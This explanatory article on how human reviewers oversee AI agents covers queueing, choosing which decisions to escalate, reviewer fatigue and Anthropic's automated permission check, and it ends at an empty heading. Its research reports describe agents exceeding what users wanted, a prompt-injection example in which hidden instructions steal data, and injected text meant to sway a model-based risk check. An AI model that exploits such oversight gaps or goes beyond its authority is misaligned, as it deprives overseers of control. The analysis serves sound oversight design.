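Escalating fewer cases shortens the wait immediately. Going back from 24.5% to 20% would bring it down to 3.3 minutes, but 90 more cases a day would go ahead without review. About seven of them would be wrong if the agent made errors on them at its average rate, but the actual number depends on which cases the shop stops escalating. Besanson suggests also reducing arrivals by giving the agent a summary of the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. He argues that for a saturated queue, halving arrivals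 this way would help more than adding staff. By the formula, halving them would bring the mean wait down to about 17 seconds, compared with three minutes if the shop added a sixth reviewer, but he doesn't measure whether a summary would halve them.

His remedies include "tightening" the rule that triggers escalation, although he also warns that this sends more cases to the queue. Tightening can help only if it means asking earlier, so that the reviewer has more time before the action is due.

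### A company that doubled its output of code

The best evidence on what happens when agents outpace reviewers comes from software development. Programmers propose a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI programming tools.

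To estimate the effect of AI on output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using the tools. To account for company-wide trends, they compared these changes with those of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

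Pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

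He and colleagues also found that, after the mandate, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 22% longer overall than others, and about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. The comparison is between pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. The wait for the first human review was about 15% longer. So the extra delay came both from waiting for a reviewer and from reviewers taking longer once they had started. The Erlang C formula would treat the slower reviewing as a lower service rate.

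Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests in late 2025 took at least 66 hours from the first line of work to the merge. This figure then fell, but for pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The researchers conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work bypass its human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

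Quality didn't visibly suffer. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its changes than before. Authors fixed bugs more often after an AI-authored change, but they also added features more often, by almost the same amount, which suggests that they were busier. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and would miss serious incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also applied the AI label itself, perhaps more readily to safer changes, so the comparisons between labelled and unlabelled work show only a correlation. Reviewers' load doubled at one enthusiastic company with unlimited tool budgets, so that figure shouldn't be treated as typical.

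### Agents that sit idle

Anthropic studied its own staff and also found that people were the bottleneck. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so reviewing agents' work by reading all of it isn't realistic even at a company that makes them. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

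The most quoted finding is that agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, and Business Today both report this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for people, which is a much weaker claim. In an hour-long session with ten minutes of delay, that would mean eight minutes of waiting, not the 48 implied by the stronger version. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the report as finding that agents wait longer than they work, which fits the stronger version.

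Even if the figure is 80% of all session time, it doesn't show that the wait harmed anybody. An employee who reads an agent's question at six in the evening and answers it at nine the next morning adds 15 hours of waiting, which is harmless if nobody needed the work overnight. The business also pays no wages to an agent while it waits. Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

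The refund shop can have the opposite problem. After its agent escalates a case, it can start on the next customer's request, so it might be busy all day while 47 customers wait for a reviewer. The agent's idle time wouldn't reflect this delay, so the shop should track how long its customers have been waiting and how many cases have passed their deadline.

It also shouldn't try to keep its reviewers fully occupied. The average wait stays at 3.3 minutes because reviewers have no case to review 20% of the time. If a manager cut the team to four to eliminate this idle time, the queue would grow without limit.

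### Why agents' pull requests often merge quickly

Studies of public code seem to contradict the evidence from He and colleagues' company. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in projects on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with as many from people. The agents' requests merged faster on average, although the paper describes most of the differences between the two groups as small in practice. If reviewers are the bottleneck, agents' work should be piling up instead.

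This is largely because many of these pull requests never waited for an independent reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of its pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human work. That developer already knows what the change is for and doesn't have to wait for anyone. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that where the person running the agent can also merge its work, as is common with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, projects accept its fixes as they would a maintainer's own. Codex produced almost two-thirds of the 9,428 agent pull requests from which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew their sample.

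The results differ when someone else has to approve the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* also looked at five projects where almost all of the agent pull requests came from Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Once approved, they merged at nearly the same rate, 95% for agents and 96% for people. But people could often merge their own work without approval. In one project, human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests, while only eight of the agent's 97 were merged. Studies that time only merged pull requests leave out the ones that reviewers rejected or never got to.

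*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI tools were the only recorded reviewers for 58% of the agent pull requests that received a review. The figure for human pull requests was 53%, so automated review can't explain much of the difference in speed. People may also read code without leaving a comment, which these records would miss.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones and found that the agents' were smaller, which should make them quicker to review. Of the agents' pull requests, 77% were merged, compared with 83% of the human ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, AI-authored pull requests were larger than the others.

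A comparison of speed also depends on how long researchers follow each pull request, because the slowest ones drop out if the records end too soon. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) used agent records that ended in July 2025, but collected the outcomes of human pull requests in June 2026. In its sample for comparing speed, however, the median human pull request had less time to be resolved than the median agent one, 36 days compared with 50. The study also had to check separately for pull requests merged within two minutes without any review or comment, since these don't show how long review takes.

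Practice may be changing as well. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human work. The opposite happened at He and colleagues' company. Agarwal and colleagues warn that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

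So a short time to merge can mean that review was quick or that it never happened. The refund shop would have the same problem if it recorded only when each refund went out. It needs to record when the agent asked for review, when a reviewer opened the case and when she decided it. It also needs to mark cases that timed out or that nobody reviewed.

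## Choosing which decisions to send to a reviewer

The shop's reviewers can check at most a quarter of the agent's decisions, so the rest must go ahead unreviewed. A review is worth its cost only if it is likely enough to prevent an expensive enough mistake. Some refunds are far riskier than others, so how much the reviewers help depends heavily on which cases the shop sends them.

### What one review is worth

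A review prevents harm only if the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The value of one review is then:

*V* = *p* × *k* × *H* − *t* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *k* is the catch rate, *H* is the cost of an error, *t* is the cost of the reviewer's time and *d* is the cost of the delay.

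Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $80 on average, reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, and six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $4. Delaying a refund by a few minutes costs almost nothing, so *d* can be left out. If the shop escalates its 400 riskiest decisions and these contain 100 of the day's 160 errors, the agent is wrong in 25% of them. Each review then prevents an average of 0.25 × 0.70 × $80 = $14 of harm for $4 of time. The other 1,600 decisions contain 60 errors, or 3.75%. Reviewing one of these would prevent only $2.10 of harm on average, so the shop should skip those reviews.

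About 90 errors a day still get through, because reviewers miss 30 of the 100 errors sent to them and nobody reviews the other 60. Those 90 errors are 4.5% of all decisions, compared with 8% if the shop reviewed nothing.

The shop gains $4,000 a day by reviewing only the riskiest 400 of its 2,000 decisions. If it also reviewed the other 1,600, it would lose $1.90 on each, which would cut the gain to $960. A manager who saw only the average across all 2,000 might miss this loss and hire fifteen more reviewers to check everything, because a review prevents $4.48 of harm on average, slightly more than it costs.

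*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models all of an agent's actions as equally risky. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and nothing otherwise. Reviewing only some actions can be cheapest in this model only because it also lets unreviewed errors cause further errors. When the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. When it is 80% of the review cost, the policy leaves 8% unreviewed. The parameters are illustrative, not estimates. Spreading errors matter for an agent that builds each step on the last, but one customer's refund hardly affects the next, so the shop's reason to review only some refunds is instead that they differ in risk.

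"Riskiest" should mean the largest expected loss, not the highest chance of error. If a mistake costs the amount of the refund, a 10% chance of error on a $600 refund is riskier (an expected loss of $60) than a 30% chance on a $30 refund ($9).

The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by overturning a correct decision. If she overturned 2% of the correct decisions she saw, and each mistake cost $80, reviewing a risky case would be worth $1.20 less and reviewing a safe one $1.54 less. The reduction is larger for safe cases because the agent decides a larger share of them correctly.

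### Rules about stakes

The simplest way to select cases is a written rule based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, suggests a baseline in which the agent can read data on its own, a low-risk change needs one reviewer's approval, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers.

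AWS wants the final assessment of an action's risk to come from fixed logic, not a language model. If a model reads the same text as the agent, whoever wrote that text can try to influence the model. A customer could write in her refund request that the case is routine and needs no checking, but this wouldn't affect a rule that compares the refund amount with $200.

Taken literally, the baseline would send every refund to a reviewer, because every refund is a payment. The shop needs a narrower rule, such as its $200 limit. It could also use what AWS calls a persistent trust grant, where a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching actions then go ahead without review. AWS warns against broad grants, and one that covered all refunds would end review altogether. The shop could reasonably limit the grant to refunds under $50 for parcels the courier has recorded as lost.

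Combining escalation conditions can also overload reviewers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates an action if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set limit. Each condition added with "or" can lengthen the queue but not shorten it. If each of the three applied to 10% of the shop's decisions, independently of the others, the rule would escalate 27% of decisions, or 54 an hour, and the reviewers can clear only 50.

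The main weakness of these rules is that they depend on how serious an error would be but very little on how likely it is. A $240 refund for a coat that the warehouse has already checked in is almost certainly correct, yet the $200 rule sends it to a reviewer. The same rule lets the agent refuse a refund on a $60 jacket with a worn lining without review, even though the policy is unclear and the agent is more or less guessing.

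### A risk score and a threshold

A risk score estimates the chance that a decision is wrong. The shop could train a small model on past verdicts, using facts such as how late the return is, what the customer paid and whether her message mentions damage. The shop would then escalate any decision that scored above a threshold. By the formula, a review breaks even when *p* = *t* / (*kH*), which is $4 / (0.70 × $80), or about 7%.

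This threshold works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the decisions with a score of 10% are wrong. A score that ranks cases well but gives the wrong percentages is still useful, because the shop can escalate the 400 highest-scoring cases each day. If the reviewers are fully booked, the threshold should be higher than 7% even with a calibrated score, because each extra case displaces another that might be more valuable to review.

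*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) calculates the share of all decisions that are wrong and pass such a filter as the overall error rate multiplied by the share of errors the filter misses. Its own filter sends doubtful work to a second language model, not to a person, but the same calculation applies. The shop's agent is wrong 8% of the time and the filter misses 60 of the 160 errors, or 37.5%, so 3% of all decisions are errors that nobody reviews. The error rate has to be measured on ordinary work, because the tester chooses the proportion of errors in a test set with planted errors, although such a set can show how many of them the filter detects.

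Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists factors that might inform the decision to escalate, including the consequences, whether the action is reversible, how novel the case is and whether a qualified person is available. She warns against combining these factors into an unexplained score. A reviewer who sees "late return, customer mentions a zip" knows where to look, without having to work out what might be wrong from "risk: 31%" alone.

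A finer signal doesn't always save work. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests how to deploy agents in companies, compared two ways of routing cases to people. One used only a confidence signal, and the other also escalated every case the agent had judged indeterminate, even when the signal showed high confidence. Averaged over 496 policies, the second method sent 48.9% of cases to review and the first sent 53.0%, although the paper included the second as an example of what not to do.

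### Letting the agent ask for help

The agent could also decide when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the best threshold, assuming the person is always right. The agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). At the shop, where a review costs $4 and an error costs $80, the threshold is 95%. Because the shop's reviewers catch only 70% of errors, a review is worth less and the threshold falls to about 93%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), in which a junior agent can hand its task to a senior one, also lowers the threshold when the helper is less reliable, and raises it when finishing the task alone would take a lot more work.

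Choosing which decisions to escalate is difficult because the agent has to know how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the main test, the model was also told how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would escalate half the time.

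The results varied widely, even between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini switched at 53% accuracy and GPT-5-nano at 91%. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was above 100%, which implies that it would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint indicated certainty. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

Without the hint, the models' choices reflected their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's choices implied an average accuracy of 80%, close to its true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

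Instructions helped some models. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was told that an error was four times as bad as escalating, it made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. When it could also reason at length before answering, the figure rose to 79%. The instruction and longer reasoning together raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 65% to 87%.

Training on worked examples of the cost calculation raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision that it hadn't seen in training. But without the hint that gave its error rate, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply an error rate it was given, which is much easier than estimating its own.

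An agent also has no reason to ask about something it has overlooked, as happened with the coat's broken zip. The shop should therefore treat the agent's requests for help as an extra reason to escalate, but it shouldn't skip a review that another rule requires because the agent is confident.

### Learning when a person does better

A review doesn't help if the reviewer would make the same mistake as the agent. Learned deferral addresses this by training a model to predict, for each case, whether the reviewer or the agent is more likely to be right.

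*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of passing some decisions to a person back to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this approach ignores how good the person is, and proposed a system that also learns from the person's errors. Later researchers improved the training method and extended it to teams of experts.

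Alves and colleagues' own system, DeCCaF, has three parts. One model estimates the chance that a bank-account application is fraudulent. A second estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of applications to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth the researchers couldn't distinguish its results from those of random assignment.

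The refund shop could copy only part of this method. DeCCaF trained on about 2,900 past decisions by each analyst, all with known outcomes. The shop has outcomes for returned parcels but not for refusals.

DeCCaF also assumes that an analyst is as accurate on her hundredth case as on her first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already judged and sends her fewer as she tires. In its experiments, the simulated reviewers' accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then declined. FALCON did better than four earlier methods on four image datasets. On one, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across different ways of splitting the work between person and machine, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method. Its advantage was smallest when the simulated person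 hardly tired.

### Why more review can catch fewer errors

Turan credits both systems and applies their ideas to approving agents' actions. He used the same 125 programming-agent actions he had used to measure disagreement. A language model scored most of them for risk, fixed rules handled the clear cases, and every action that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

This reviewer makes no mistakes for a certain number of cases, called her capacity. After that, her chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each case, to a minimum of 20%. If her capacity is 25, her chance is 60% at her 45th case and 20% from her 65th case onward.

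If the system escalates too few actions, dangerous ones go ahead without review. If it escalates too many, the reviewer is already tired when the dangerous ones arrive. In the simulation, the safest escalation rate was between 64% and 72%, depending on the reviewer's capacity.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
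|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part. Turan simulated the fatigue, used language-model personas as raters to measure disagreement, and treated his own labels as correct. He says the result follows from his assumption that reviewers get worse as cases pile up. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. His rates also can't be applied to the refund shop, because he labelled 83 of his 125 actions as dangerous, whereas the shop's agent is wrong only 8% of the time.

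The mechanism could still affect the shop. Suppose the shop doubled its escalations to 800 a day, and these contained 130 of the 160 errors. At a 70% catch rate, the reviewers would stop 91 errors instead of 70. But the five reviewers would have less than four minutes per case. If their catch rate fell below 54%, they would stop fewer errors than before while reviewing twice as many cases. Whether it would fall that far depends on how real reviewers respond to a heavier load, which a simulation can't determine.

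### When errors are rare

The refund agent makes enough mistakes that a quarter of its escalated decisions are wrong. Many agents make serious mistakes far less often, and for those agents even a good check sends reviewers mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are bad. An automatic check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It sends reviewers nine bad actions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve of the cases they review is bad.

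Catching more of the bad actions would hardly change this, because a check that caught all ten would still send the reviewer about 100 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would shrink the queue to 19 cases, nine of them bad. Jarmak recommends fixed rules for any violation with an exact definition, because a model that has to infer the violation is less consistent and no better at detecting it.

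She also recommends converting percentages into the number of cases people will have to review. A 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 needless reviews for every million harmless actions. Overall accuracy is even less informative than the false-alarm rate. The check in the example is right about 99% of the time, but a check that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

A queue of mostly false alarms may still be worth reviewing if bad actions are expensive enough. At the shop's costs, reviewing one of the 109 cases would prevent about $4.60 of harm on average, barely more than the $4 the review costs. If each bad action cost $10,000, the same review would prevent about $580. The company should pay for the reviews in that case, but it would have to keep its reviewers alert through eleven harmless cases for every bad one.

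### Reviewing a random sample of the rest

All of these methods look for errors that somebody has anticipated. If the shop reviews only what its rules and scores select, it will never see the mistakes they miss. It may conclude that its selection works well, because every error it knows about came from an escalated case. A score trained only on those cases would miss the same kinds of mistakes.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme example with artificial data. The true value of the comparison being measured fell from 0.0065 to −0.104, but the visible records didn't change, so the estimate made from them stayed at 0.0105. No analysis of those records could have revealed the drop, so someone had to check a sample of the true results to find it.

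So the shop should also review a random sample of the decisions it didn't escalate. Suppose it picks 40 of the 1,600 each day. Reviewers can check these after the fact, whenever the queue is empty. By the formula, each of these reviews loses $1.90, so the sample costs the shop at least $76 a day. The shop learns how often its unreviewed decisions are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain.

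The decisions sent to a reviewer have to be chosen at random. A reviewer who picks the ones that look interesting will find more errors, but nobody can tell how many similar cases she passed over.

### Weighting the sample

Over 20 working days, the shop's reviewers see all 8,000 escalated cases and a random 800 of the 32,000 others. Assume for now that they spot every error. They find 2,000 errors among the escalated cases and 30 in the random sample. Adding these up gives 2,030 errors in 8,800 reviews, or 23%. This is nearly three times the true rate, because the shop reviews all of its riskiest cases and only a fortieth of the rest.

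To correct for this, each reviewed case has to count for as many cases as it represents. An escalated case counts once, and a sampled case counts 40 times because it had a one-in-40 chance of selection. The estimate is then 2,000 + (30 × 40) = 3,200 errors in 40,000 decisions, or 8%.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each case's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. It also works when the chances differ. Suppose 200 of the 1,600 unescalated decisions each day are late returns, which the shop wants to watch closely, so it samples 20 of those and 20 of the other 1,400. Over 20 days, reviewers find 20 errors among the late returns, each representing 10 cases, and 14 among the others, each representing 70. The estimate is (20 × 10) + (14 × 70) = 1,180 errors, or 59 a day. Giving every case the same weight of 40 would produce an estimate of 68 a day.

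*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that very small chances of selection make such estimates unstable. If the shop sampled one in 1,000 cases of some kind, a single error found among them would add 1,000 to the estimated total. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) still recommends random human audits as the default when there is a budget for them. If the evaluator sets the chances of selection in advance, the estimate is right on average even when an automated grader (a model or program that judges runs in place of a person) is wrong about the other cases.

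An estimate from a small random sample is right on average but imprecise. Thirty errors in 800 sampled cases are consistent with roughly 40 to 80 missed errors a day. A single day's sample of 40 has about a one-in-five chance of containing no errors. Even a month with no errors in the sample wouldn't rule out six missed errors a day. Random sampling is therefore good for measuring common mistakes but poor for finding rare disasters, which need rules that select decisions for review by their stakes.

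The estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they caught only 70% of the errors in the random sample, they would find 21 instead of 30, and the shop would estimate 42 missed errors a day instead of 60. Since the sample has only 40 cases a day, the shop can have a second person check them.

Once the shop has enough of these audits, it can decide whether to escalate fewer cases. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes that fraud teams let a system act alone only while recent random audits support it. The method's guarantee covers the number of errors, not their cost. It requires every case to have the same chance of being audited, and a limit, set in advance, on how fast the error rate can change during the period. The paper tested the method with simulated audits, and notes that changes in the system's scores don't reveal how fast the error rate is changing.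 If the shop rewrites its returns policy in March, it can't use February's audits to justify skipping reviews in April.

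## Getting careful verdicts from reviewers

The refund shop's reviews are worth their cost only if the reviewers notice mistakes. At the assumed catch rate of 70%, reviewing a risky case prevents $14 of harm and costs $4 of a reviewer's time. At 20%, it would prevent $4 of harm, just enough to cover that cost. In one large test, people approving a programming agent's commands caught less than 14% of the dangerous ones.

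### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

A reviewer can miss an error because she has stopped reading the requests, trusts the agent more than the evidence in front of her, or no longer knows the work well enough to recognize it.

Approval fatigue can set in within a single session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. A rising approval rate is therefore poor evidence that an agent has improved.

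Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a reviewer opens the case of the coat with the broken zip and first reads the agent's draft, a fluent letter that cites the 30-day limit. She checks the date, sees that the coat arrived 41 days ago, and approves the refusal without reaching the sentence about the zip. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "anchoring" for this effect of seeing the machine's answer first. They also report that experienced developers rely on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

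Reviewers can become less careful as an agent improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much work reaches reviewers, cites research showing that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them.

Loss of skill takes longer. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does on its own, the less practice its operators get, although they still have to take over when it fails. Mitchell and her co-authors apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They have little direct evidence for agents and rely largely on programmers' accounts of their own work and studies of other AI tools, such as an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines,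 and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks that person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a reasonable argument for expecting more strain, but it doesn't show how much skill reviewers lose or how quickly.

Careless approvals also affect the agent if the company trains it on them. Of the shop's 400 escalated decisions a day, 100 are wrong, and reviewers miss 30 of those. If they also approve all 300 correct ones, 9% of their approvals are wrong, slightly more than the agent's 8% error rate before any review. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on such approvals could reward an agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful.

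### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the test mentioned at the start. In August, the company changed its programming agent's default so that an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether risky actions go ahead. Anthropic compared the check with people to support the change.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run even if approved.

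The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that testers rejected.

The testers would also have added little to the check. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers stopped six of those, or 5%. Together, the check and the testers would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

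Testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same.

The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for reviewers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. They may reasonably have assumed that no command could do much damage in a test environment, while a developer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. The drop from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between people, because those who click through prompts fastest are likely to reach 50 sooner. The post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check would have stopped in the same study. That number matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command.

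Even if developers with something at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%.

### How people respond to real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. These figures are consistent with inattention but don't prove it, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

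An approval rate is informative only alongside an error rate. At the refund shop, 25% of the 400 decisions escalated each day are wrong, or 100 errors. If reviewers approved 97% of the 400, they would reject 12, so they could catch at most 12 of the 100 errors.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although they may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better.

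Anthropic also looked at harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

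This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a setting at random. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under one setting, that setting's percentage would be lower even if the number of harmful sessions were the same. The company's own pipeline selected the sessions and a model graded them, so the result would be more convincing if people independently checked a sample.

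### Replacing the reviewer with an automated check

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts the case against constant prompting. But in a reply on his blog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material that the agent reads. In his example, the agent is told to download some files before running a program's tests. The instruction looks harmless, but the downloading tool steals data, and he doesn't see how any version of the check could prevent this. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

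Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, explains why the check makes mistakes. The check is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't influence the result. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders those actions. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

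The result also depends heavily on the test. OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate* summarises an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The miss rate was 81%, largely because the check didn't examine file edits, which the agent could use to make changes.

Anthropic concedes that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for users who approve every action carefully. Its August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company's testers caught one dangerous command in seven, but a reviewer who gets one important request a day may catch more than someone who has just clicked through 50 trivial ones. The study didn't test this, so the advice is plausible but unproven.

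The refund shop could use such a check to block actions that its agent should never take, such as exporting the customer list. But the 89% figure is weak evidence about whether a check could spot a wrong refund. A correct payment of $240 and a mistaken one look the same as commands. They differ in how the policy applies to a worn lining, and a reviewer still has to read the case to judge that.

### What happens when reviewers have less time

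Naito cites evidence from patent offices for the claim that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time per case. The original study is Frakes and Wasserman's working paper *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), later published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* (2017).

A US patent examiner has to grant an application unless she can state a reason to reject it. The most demanding reason to show is that the invention is obvious, because she has to piece together several earlier documents. Each promotion cuts the time she is expected to spend on a case by roughly 10 to 15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade 7 gets 45.1 hours, and one at grade 14 gets 23.4.

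Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. As examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14, their time per case fell by about half, and the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The average grant rate across all examiners was 68%. With promotion, examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness.

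The additional patents that senior examiners granted were renewed less often by their owners and cited less by later patents. This suggests that the patents were weaker, although a senior examiner might also be better at recognising a good application. Experience doesn't explain the pattern well, because grant rates jumped at promotions instead of climbing steadily with years of service. Reduced supervision after the top promotions could have raised grant rates by itself, but rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where supervision didn't change.

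The size of the effect won't carry over from cases that take days to cases that take six minutes, but the direction probably will. The refund shop has the same asymmetry as the patent office if a reviewer can approve a decision with one click but has to write a correction to reject it. When 49 cases an hour arrive and the queue is growing, approving is the quickest way to shorten it. A manager who rewards reviewers for the number of cases they clear would add to the pressure to approve.

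### Asking less often about larger decisions

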